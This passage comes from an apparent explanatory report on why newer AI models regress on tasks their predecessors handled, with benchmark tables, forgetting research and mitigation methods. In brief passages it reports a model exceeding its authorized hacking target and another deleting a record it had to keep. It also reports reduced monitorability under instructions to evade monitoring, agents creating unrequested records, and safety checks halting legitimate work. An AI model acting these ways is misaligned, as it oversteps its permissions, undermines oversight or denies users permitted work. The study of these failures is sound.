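|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
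| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. Across the 2,700 comparisons (900 items for each of three pairs of models), items improved in 255 and got worse in 202. So if each item counts as a task, none of these newer models dominates the older one it was compared with. The losses are also large enough that at least 3% of the items in every row still count as worse when the minimum change is raised from 20 to 25 points.

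From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 92 items improved and 56 got worse. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, 67 improved and 77 got worse, and the share of correct answers over all 900 items fell from 63.9% to 63.0%.

If each whole benchmark counts as one task, GPT-5.5 strictly dominates GPT-5.4, because its average is higher on all three. Even on that lenient reading, Sol does not dominate GPT-5.5, because its average on the mathematics problems is 4.1 points lower. Each model gave 5,000 answers to these 100 problems, so the standard error of the difference is at most one point, and the fall is real for this set. It is less certain that Sol is worse at olympiad problems in general. Its score fell on 15 problems and rose on nine, and if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time.

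Some losses disappear at the next release. The two successive steps produced a total of 133 losses, but Sol was worse than GPT-5.4 on only 69 items. A company that skips a release may therefore see fewer changes than one that adopts each model in turn.

Grouping the SuperGPQA questions by subject or difficulty supports a version of the broad-skills reading. On the 57 medical questions, GPT-5.5 scored 3.2 points lower than GPT-5.4, and Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. Scores on the 180 science questions barely changed across the three models (62.8%, 63.4% and 62.9%). At this effort setting, the average rose from GPT-5.4 to Sol by 8.4 points on questions that the benchmark labels easy, by 2.7 on the middle ones and by only 0.1 on the hard ones.

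Xu and Wu also checked how much a single answer per item would show, by drawing one of each model's 50 answers at random. These single answers showed 175 changes from right to wrong. Only 87 of them were on items that had reliably got worse, and eight were on items that had reliably improved. Of the 202 items that had reliably got worse, the single answers showed no change on 105 and an improvement on ten.

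### Right answers in the wrong form

Most of Sol's loss on IFBench disappears under looser marking. The benchmark's official checking program marks each answer both exactly as the model wrote it (strict) and after a fixed set of formatting clean-up steps (loose). Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but the difference was 0.04 points under loose marking, where both models scored just under 70%.

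Out of 15,000 answers, Sol got 585 fewer right than GPT-5.5 under the strict rule, almost entirely because it had 581 more format failures. The number of plainly wrong answers was nearly the same (4,528 for GPT-5.5 and 4,534 for Sol).

For a company whose software reads the answers automatically, those 581 answers are failures, much like the code that GPT-4 wrapped in formatting marks in June 2023, though a person reading them might not notice anything wrong. Under the fourth reading, Sol probably kept the ability and lost only a habit in most of these cases. But IFBench measures exact compliance, so someone could fairly reply that the exactness is the ability. Testing Sol with an added reminder about format would help to decide, since a mere habit should be easy to correct. The near-tie under loose marking is also only an average, so there may still be gains and losses on individual prompts.

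Sol got more olympiad problems wrong than GPT-5.5, and neither formatting nor shorter answers can explain the drop. Sol had no format failures, compared with 26 in 5,000 answers for GPT-5.5. Its answers were also slightly longer, averaging 3,766 tokens to GPT-5.5's 3,705. GPT-5.5 had gained 7.3 points over GPT-5.4 while using about half as many tokens.

### How far these results reach

The most important limit is that Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models had room to change. For each kind of task (knowledge, mathematics and following instructions), they used the benchmark with the most inconsistent results in their pilot test. This excluded well-known benchmarks with less inconsistent results, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 4 to 15% of items that got worse therefore estimates losses on work near the edge of the models' abilities, and most users would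 see fewer.

This selection does not weaken the case against dominance, because one reliable loss is enough to make that case. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks for inconsistency rather than for losses, drew the items before the main test, and excluded the pilot answers from the results.

Other features of the design raise more doubt about what caused the losses than about whether they occurred. Xu and Wu tested the models one after another, so a temporary fault at OpenAI could have affected only one of them. The models may also do different amounts of work at "medium" effort. On SuperGPQA, Sol's answers were a quarter shorter than GPT-5.5's, and a higher effort setting might recover some of the lost questions. And official answers are sometimes wrong, as Zhong and colleagues found when they checked items that a larger model seemed to fail.

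All the items were single questions, without tools or long projects. Some evidence suggests that losses also occur in office work. Xu and Wu cite a test by the data company Toloka, which ran 711 business workflows five times each on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and found individual tasks on which GPT-5.6 did worse.

### GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its launch tables have 38 rows with scores for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra is ahead in every one. Five of those rows concern safety and honesty, and the rest concern capability. A selection shows how much the leads vary:

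| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games without instructions) | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Exploiting software flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (computer use) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 90.4% | 91.5% |
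| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Taken at face value, this is strict dominance with benchmarks as the tasks. On a few of them it comes close to dominance on single items too, because a nearly perfect score leaves no room for losses. For any item t,

p_old(t) − p_new(t) ≤ 1 − p_new(t)

since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time. If one averages over a benchmark, the losses can't add up to more than the newer model's own failure rate. Astra's failure rate on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 2.4%, so whatever it lost there comes to at most 2.4 points of the average, while its net gain is 14.6. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, and there the test could not have recorded any loss at all.

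The argument doesn't apply to benchmarks with mid-range scores. Astra's gain of 0.4 points on LifeSciBench could come from a few improved items or from many gains and losses that nearly cancel. The second is more likely, given what Xu and Wu found when they examined gains of 1 to 7 points.

OpenAI also chose which benchmarks to show, and reported each model's best score at any effort setting. Using the best score is a reasonable way to measure capability, but the test set-ups were not always equal. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an additional instruction to keep its changes small and follow the code's existing conventions. In the footnote to the scores, OpenAI mentions this instruction only for Astra.

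The set-up made the most difference on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% in a second set-up, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% beside what appears to be a standard result for Sol. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted a note in which OpenAI estimated that Sol would score around 30% in the set-up it used for Astra.

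So the like-for-like gain is either from 7.8% to 62.7% or from roughly 30% to 99.9%. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the 92 points in the table. With the second set-up, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

### Astra in outside tests

Outside tests gave more mixed results. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the same score, 61, for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the testing company's Intelligence Index, an average over a range of benchmarks. OpenAI's 38-row table includes the same index, with Astra ahead by 61.2 to 60.9.

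Despite that near-tie, several scores changed substantially, some up and some down. Astra gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions for which OpenAI had given no Sol score. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose by four points and its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Astra also gained about 80 points on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, but its presentation score dropped, and Sol still leads all models on that part.

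Against this, Astra lost about 80 points on GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations. It also lost two or three points on each of three others, covering customer support for a bank, scientific programming, and reasoning over long documents. The 80-point changes are in Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

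If Artificial Analysis uses the usual scale, a difference of 80 points means that Sol's work on the occupational tasks would beat Astra's in about 61% of direct comparisons. That is a noticeable loss on tasks close to what many customers pay for. The falls of two or three points are weaker evidence, because differences that small can arise by chance on a benchmark of a few hundred items.

Results on long documents depend on the task. In OpenAI's table, Astra raised the score from 73.8% to 96.3% for picking out the right one of eight similar passages in a text of up to a million tokens. Artificial Analysis measured reasoning over long documents and found a small decline. These results can both be true because finding a passage and drawing conclusions from it are different skills.

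Astra did better as a coding agent, where it writes and runs software over many steps. It scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, two points more than Sol, using a third as many tokens at about the same cost. But on the Intelligence Index, Astra cost 75% more per task because its price per token was two and a half times Sol's. If cost counts as a dimension, Astra does not dominate Sol on that index, even when only overall scores are compared.

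The gap between the two models is larger on Epoch AI's index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol. Given the slopes in the previous section on that index, a four-point lead near the middle of the scale means about 21 percentage points on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and eight on a shallow one like WeirdML. Astra's separate scores were 170 for mathematics, a record, and 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Astra is therefore stronger at mathematics, and slightly weaker at software engineering, than its general score would predict. These scores can't show whether Astra is worse than Sol at anything, because the ECI's formula assumes that the higher-rated model does better on every benchmark.

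Small differences in score also call for caution because Epoch AI refits all the scores in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* together whenever new results arrive. A model's rating can therefore change even if nobody has tested it again.

Artificial Analysis's index shows how much an average depends on what it includes. By the end of September, the company had moved from version 4.1.1 of the index to version 4.3.2. In Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scores five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one point below Astra. Astra therefore leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about six points on the newer version, whereas the two tied on the earlier one.

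### The later GPT-6 models

The same figures imply that, within the cheaper Sol tier, GPT-6 Sol was only about one point better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at half the price per token. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later and gained four more points. It improved by 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and by eight points in factual accuracy. It also cost 31% less per task than GPT-6 Sol.

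GPT-6.1 Sol is about the closest of these releases to an all-round improvement on its predecessor, but Artificial Analysis found that its presentation rating on AA-Briefcase fell slightly. It also wrote 10 to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, so the saving did not come from using fewer output tokens.

Higher effort settings do not always produce higher scores. In the test of GPT-6.1 Sol, the model scored three points higher on coding work at its second-highest setting than at its highest, which put it one point above Astra instead of two points below. Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up with reasoning switched off, but only 17.5% at low effort. Comparing two releases at the same setting may therefore understate what one of them can do.

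GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) notes that it and Claude Fable 5.2 top the ECI. Epoch AI also gave six models, including these two, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The ECI ranking suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger overall than GPT-6 Astra. Finding out whether it got worse at any task would require repeating Xu and Wu's experiment with the two models.

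### Easy questions

Xu and Wu's items were hard, but a newer model might also get easy ones wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

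The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a much stricter rule, under which a model passes a family only if it answers consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Under this rule, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

That fall is smaller than it may seem. A model that had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, would get all 16 answers (four tries at each of four prompts) right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors cluster on particular prompts. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where additional reasoning helped far less than it did on text.

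Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on the exam, 92.4%. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no model from Google, which made the exam, came first. GPT-6.2 Astra's score means that even it failed at least once in about ten of the 136 families. An older model that handled one of those prompts more reliably would beat it on that item.

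The exam is poorly suited to finding tasks on which a newer model does worse, though. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, got it wrong in four tries. This excluded the questions where one would look for a loss, those that all five models always answered correctly but a later model might fail. The selection also makes GPT-5.5 look worse than it would on a random set of easy questions, so a newer model's lead over it on this exam would overstate the improvement. The spread among the 18 models is still informative. Some small, fast models got nearly every family right at least once but passed fewer than one in five under the strict rule.

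### Changes in behaviour

Some differences between these releases are in what a model does by default or what its developer allows, which capability scores don't measure. OpenAI tests typical behavior separately from capability. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, it explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which reflect most people's use, and capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper limit.

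Astra seems to have improved in most of these respects. OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding refusals of harmless ones, two goals that usually conflict. In another test, which gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

The same update on GPT-5.6 included OpenAI's first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18. OpenAI says Astra applies the limits for these users more consistently than Sol. A later release that scored lower on these tests would be worse for a parent or a school, but the score would not be evidence that the model had become less capable.

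In Astra's system card, which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI reports that Astra's "monitorability" has decreased, meaning that people and programs find it harder to detect misconduct by reading its written reasoning. In these tests, the model was explicitly told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes the decrease to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. These abilities also make the model harder to supervise, so Astra would do worse than its predecessor if the list of tasks included "reason in a way that others can check".

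Restrictions can also keep an ability from users. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards that apply to customers. The version it sells refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which security staff use to show that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for approved defenders.

Developers sometimes decide that a newer model behaves too badly to release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Comparisons of successive releases include only models that passed their developer's checks, so further training probably makes models worse more often than the public record shows.

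### Did Astra get "dumber"?

Some users have complained that Astra "got dumber" after its launch, as many did about GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the tests above took place around the launch, so they can't show whether it got worse later. The little evidence from later in the month shows no sign of a decline. At the end of September, Astra was still ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was larger than at launch, although the change of version accounts for at least some of the increase.

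The complaints could still be true of the product. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up falls from 62.7% at maximum effort to 38.6% at medium, and software that preserves its reasoning between requests adds another 37 points at maximum effort. If OpenAI lowered the default effort setting or changed that software, users would see a much weaker Astra with the same weights. This happened on a smaller scale when OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's new safety checks sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

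However, a model can seem to get worse without changing, because people notice failures more once the novelty wears off and bring harder tasks to a model that has impressed them. A fair test would run the same items many times at launch and again a few weeks later, both in ChatGPT and through the API with fixed settings. A drop in scores only in ChatGPT would point to its settings or surrounding software, while a drop in both would suggest that OpenAI had changed the model.

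## Why does a newer model fail at things its predecessor could do?

The newer model either lacks the ability or has it but doesn't show it under the test conditions. Two of the five main causes, less room to store facts and training that overwrites old skills, can remove an ability. The other three (developers' trade-offs, too much reasoning, and prompts written for the old model) usually only hide it.

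### Less room for facts

A smaller model is cheaper to run but can store fewer facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better design can't make up for this. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened the way it can work out a sum, so it has to store it. Picking one year out of 500 takes about nine bits, and earlier research estimated that a network can store two to four bits per weight.

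Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, in seven tiers from well known to very obscure, and used the 1,311 that passed a check for ambiguity. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, scores at a given size rose by about two points a month. A developer can therefore build a smaller model that is better at reasoning than its predecessor but answers fewer factual questions correctly.

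Several newer models did score lower than older ones:

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | GPT-4o mini | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | GPT-4o | 65.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% |

These scores can fall even if a newer model stores as many facts as its predecessor, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li thinks refusals explain most of the recent drops. GPT-4o mini's drop is more likely due to its size, since it belongs to a smaller class of model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cause of GPT-4o's drop is unclear. A drop of 3.2 points would correspond to a model about 1.6 times smaller than GPT-4, but Li's size estimates can be wrong by a factor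 of three, and each model answered each question only once.

A fairer test would have both models guess or choose from four possible answers. If the newer model picks the right answer far more than 25% of the time on questions it had declined, it still has many of those facts. If it does no better than chance, prompting probably won't help.

A successor may also lack a fact because its developer trained it from scratch on different data. Li looked for signs of this in the models' mistakes. Two separately trained models almost never give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and at each later step up to GPT-5.4, the share was below 10%. This suggests new training runs or heavily changed base models, although each comparison rests on only 11 to 48 questions. The scores fell from 75.8%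 for GPT-5 to between 68% and 72% for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and then rose to 82.6% for GPT-5.5. If these models did come from separate runs, the facts that GPT-5.1 seems to have lost since GPT-5 are ones it never learned.

### Training that overwrites old skills

When a developer builds on an existing model, further training can make it worse at things it already does well. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Many skills depend on the same weights, and if the new examples cover only a new task, the training doesn't reward the model for keeping its old skills.

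*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a very simple model. Suppose that a model's answers are a mixture of old and new behaviour, with a share β of the old:

q = β × p_old + (1 − β) × p_new

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. If all the examples show the new behaviour, the best fit is β = 0, where β is the probability of the old behaviour, because any probability given to the old behaviour is taken from the new one. The old behaviour disappears even though the model could have kept it. If a tenth of the examples show the old behaviour, the best fit is β = 0.1, so mixing in old material (called replay) protects it.

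OpenAI had seen this problem by 2022 in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at some reading and translation tasks, and OpenAI called this loss of other abilities in exchange for better behaviour an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material reduced the losses but did not remove all of them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether a model forgets less when trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model produces itself, than with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed when the model learned the new task through reinforcement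 learning, but fell when it learned through supervised fine-tuning. In the mathematics experiment, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on the unrelated benchmarks.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning moves the model less. They measured the distance between the original model π₀ and the trained model π on questions x from the new task:

distance = average over x of KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))

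KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A curve based on this measure explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small network that read handwritten digits. The digit experiment also included training labels designed to be fully correct but as close as possible to what the network already tended to answer. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting may therefore depend on how far the training answers are from the model's own, whichever method the developer uses.

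Other studies support the finding more than the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found much less forgetting with reinforcement learning, across several tasks and model families, and attributes this to training on the model's own answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a small model's internal circuits even where the KL distance was no smaller. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always do worse than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma on answers written by a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen forgot far less than Gemma, presumably because the answers were closer to its own, and it scored higher on GPQA Diamond than the models trained by reinforcement learning.

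These experiments used small models and mostly taught them one thing at a time, whereas a frontier model is post-trained on many tasks at once. InstructGPT's losses also came from reinforcement learning, with human ratings as the reward, so although reinforcement learning seems to be the safer method, it doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its old skills.

One can test whether an overwritten skill is gone by giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model still fails, a developer can retrain it briefly on the old task. If it recovers after a few dozen examples, when a similar model without the skill needs thousands, it had kept most of the skill.

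### Trade-offs that developers choose

Some losses result from changes the developer wanted. A model that declines to answer when unsure makes fewer false statements, but also gives fewer right answers. Li found a large change of this kind between OpenAI models. When GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to answer an obscure question correctly, they gave a wrong answer rather than declining 98 to 99% of the time. For the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3 to 4%. The newer models are safer for someone who might act on a false answer, but less useful to someone who wants a best guess.

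Developers also change how long a model reasons. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, GPT-5.5 used 75 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests at the "xhigh" effort setting, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 does better on average, so using fewer tokens was mostly an improvement. But a newer model can reason less at the same setting, and it may do worse on tasks that need the extra steps.

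GPT-5.2 may need a higher reasoning effort setting than GPT-5.1 to solve some of the same problems. *Low logical reasoning performance of GPT-5.2 at medium and high reasoning effort*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports a user's test on puzzles about family relationships. GPT-5.2 did worse at medium and high effort than GPT-5.1 did at medium, but at xhigh it roughly matched GPT-5.1 at high. This is one person's test, but others can check for the same problem by raising the effort setting and seeing whether the score recovers. If it does, the newer model has the ability but may cost more to use.

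A newer model can also fail by doing more than the task requires. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 completed fewer office workflows than GPT-5.5 at matched effort settings. GPT-5.6 repeated identical software calls more often (by 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points across four comparisons) and created more unrequested records (by 2.6 to 4.3 points). Toloka used private tasks, so others can't easily check the result. If the result holds, the cause may be training that rewards persistence, which helps on long projects but does harm once the task is finished. Testing GPT-5.6 with an instruction to stop once it has made the requested change would show whether it can still do these tasks.

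### Too much reasoning

A newer model that reasons for longer by default may get worse at tasks where long reasoning reduces accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks designed to produce this effect. One describes an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right without reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length about the version with probabilities, because it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 resisted such distractions but tended to apply complicated solutions to trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes.

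In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress the longer it reasoned. Showing it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this, so the model could still make good predictions.

Part of the evidence is only a correlation. In one set-up, Gema and colleagues had each model answer a question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On counting questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the length need not have caused the errors. Other experiments avoided this problem by setting the amount of reasoning, and in those R1 showed no such drop. The researchers also found no decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks.

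Since then, researchers have interrupted models partway through their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly small open models that read images. Stopping each model at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and programming. The models produced 64% of their reasoning after their accuracy first peaked, and their final accuracy was nine points below that peak.

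Both studies use the best stopping point chosen in hindsight, which exaggerates the harm from further reasoning. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 32 stopping points, so more reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers sampled at each point, as Guan and colleagues did, the best point would typically show about 75% by luck alone, and the model would seem to have lost 25 points by the end. The bias is much smaller on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong, so it may not account for all of the nine points. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation because models abandoned correct answers more often on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is easier.

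Frontier models now seem to benefit from more reasoning on most tasks. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work for large companies, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 33.3 to 51.8 over four settings. Some other models' scores dropped, but by less than two points, which was within the margin of error. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found three cases where more effort lowered a Claude or Gemini model's accuracy, but GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 16% without reasoning to 94% at its highest setting.

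Individual tasks can still go wrong at higher effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh effort on 89 command-line tasks. The model failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five new ones. They ran each task only once per setting, and a check with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. Some cases have a clear explanation. At maximum effort, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 failed a task it had passed at lower effort, because it cleaned secrets out of a code repository so thoroughly that it deleted a record it had to preserve.

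A model that succeeds at low effort and fails at high effort has the ability, since its weights are the same at every setting. To test for this, evaluators can run the newer model many times at both settings on the items it no longer seems able to solve.

### Prompts and software built for the old model

A prompt that a company chose because it worked well on the old model may depend on that model's quirks and work badly on the new one. The most direct evidence is Yu and colleagues' grading test, in which GPT-5 Mini did worse than GPT-4o Mini under one set of instructions and better under another. The same kind of failure occurred when formatting marks spoiled GPT-4's code in June 2023, and it accounts for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's losses under strict scoring.

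The software around a model can matter even more. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the two settings that helped GPT-6 Astra also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company whose software discards earlier reasoning could easily conclude that a new model was weak, although OpenAI's test didn't compare an old model with a new one.

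The new model still has these abilities, and adapting the prompts and software to it should bring them out. Some companies also train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of an open-weight model for one task, and they have to retrain it when the underlying model changes.

### Can anyone predict the losses?

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that a newer model was about to fail where the older one would succeed. They studied six updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The simplest sign is low confidence, meaning that the new model gives its own answer a low probability. Another, likelihood drift, compares how surprising the new model's answer y is to each model:

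drift = −(1/T) × log p_old(y) + (1/T) × log p_new(y)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A high value means that the old model would have been unlikely to write it.

No single sign worked best on every kind of task. Confidence was the strongest on multiple-choice questions and easy mathematics, while drift and related measures more often added information on hard mathematics and programming. Combining several signs rarely helped. The losses on multiple-choice questions were largely questions on which the old model had been unsure, but this was much less true of programming.

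Predictions also got worse under realistic conditions. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by how often it ranks a randomly chosen loss above a randomly chosen item that wasn't a loss, so 50% is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, confidence scored 82 to 85% when they considered only questions the old model had answered correctly. A company handling new requests doesn't know which ones the old model would answer correctly, and confidence scored only 59 to 63% on the full set of questions.

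They then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points (about three problems) on a test of 164 programming problems. The old model also fails some requests that the new one would have got right. These methods also need internal data that OpenAI and other developers of closed models don't provide. And because each model gave only one answer per item, some of the "losses" may come from chance differences in wording that nobody could predict.

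Prediction is unnecessary where software can check the answer, as with code that must pass tests. A company can run the new model first and fall back on the old one if the check fails. With a reliable check, the chance of success is

1 − P(both models fail)

which is never lower than either model's own pass probability. The pair therefore dominates each model alone, at the cost of extra runs. Sun and colleagues found that a similar approach works for effort settings. Starting at the lowest and moving up only after a failed check matched or beat always using the highest, for every model and benchmark they tried.

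### Training a model to keep its predecessor's successes

Developers can also try to prevent losses during training. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Apple researchers, measured negative flips in updates of small open models, such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, after training an adapter for each task. Rates exceeded 60% in some updates and were highest for summarising, where any drop in word overlap with a reference summary counted as a flip. On the multiple-choice and mathematics tests examined in detail, 2 to 12% of items were negative flips.

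Their remedy is a "compatibility adapter". It starts as a copy of the new model's adapter for the task, and training then continues with both the old and the new model as teachers. At each token of a training example, the program checks whether the model in training predicts the right token. If it does, training pulls it towards the new model's probabilities, and if not, towards the old model's:

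loss = average over tokens of [ m × KL(old ‖ trained) + (1 − m) × KL(new ‖ trained) ]

where m is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The idea is that the old model may know something useful where the new one fails. If it doesn't, the new model at least makes familiar mistakes.

In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of items on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, and fewer errors mean fewer possible flips. But flips fell by about 40% while total errors fell by only about 24%, so the method did more than raise accuracy.

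Using the old model as a teacher helped much less when the new model was far better, because the old one had little to teach. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, flips on the same test fell by only 5%. On school mathematics, where Phi 1 got 3% right, flips fell by 2% and accuracy dropped by three points.

Older methods also have drawbacks. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models reduces flips because some of the random variation between training runs cancels out, but it requires running several models. Other methods keep parts of the old model in use alongside the new one, which takes more memory.

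MUSCLE would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it needs training examples for each task, and customers use a frontier model for more tasks than anyone can list. Echterhoff and colleagues also didn't cover updates that change how a model splits text into tokens, as Llama 3 did, and they warn that the old model's biases could carry over to the new one. Developers also have little incentive to prevent losses, because reviewers and customers compare releases mostly by average scores, and most of the harm falls on customers whose software breaks. A developer can satisfy many of those customers more easily by leaving the old model available for a while, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o after the protests in 2025.

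## Could the older model do the same with more attempts, training or tools?

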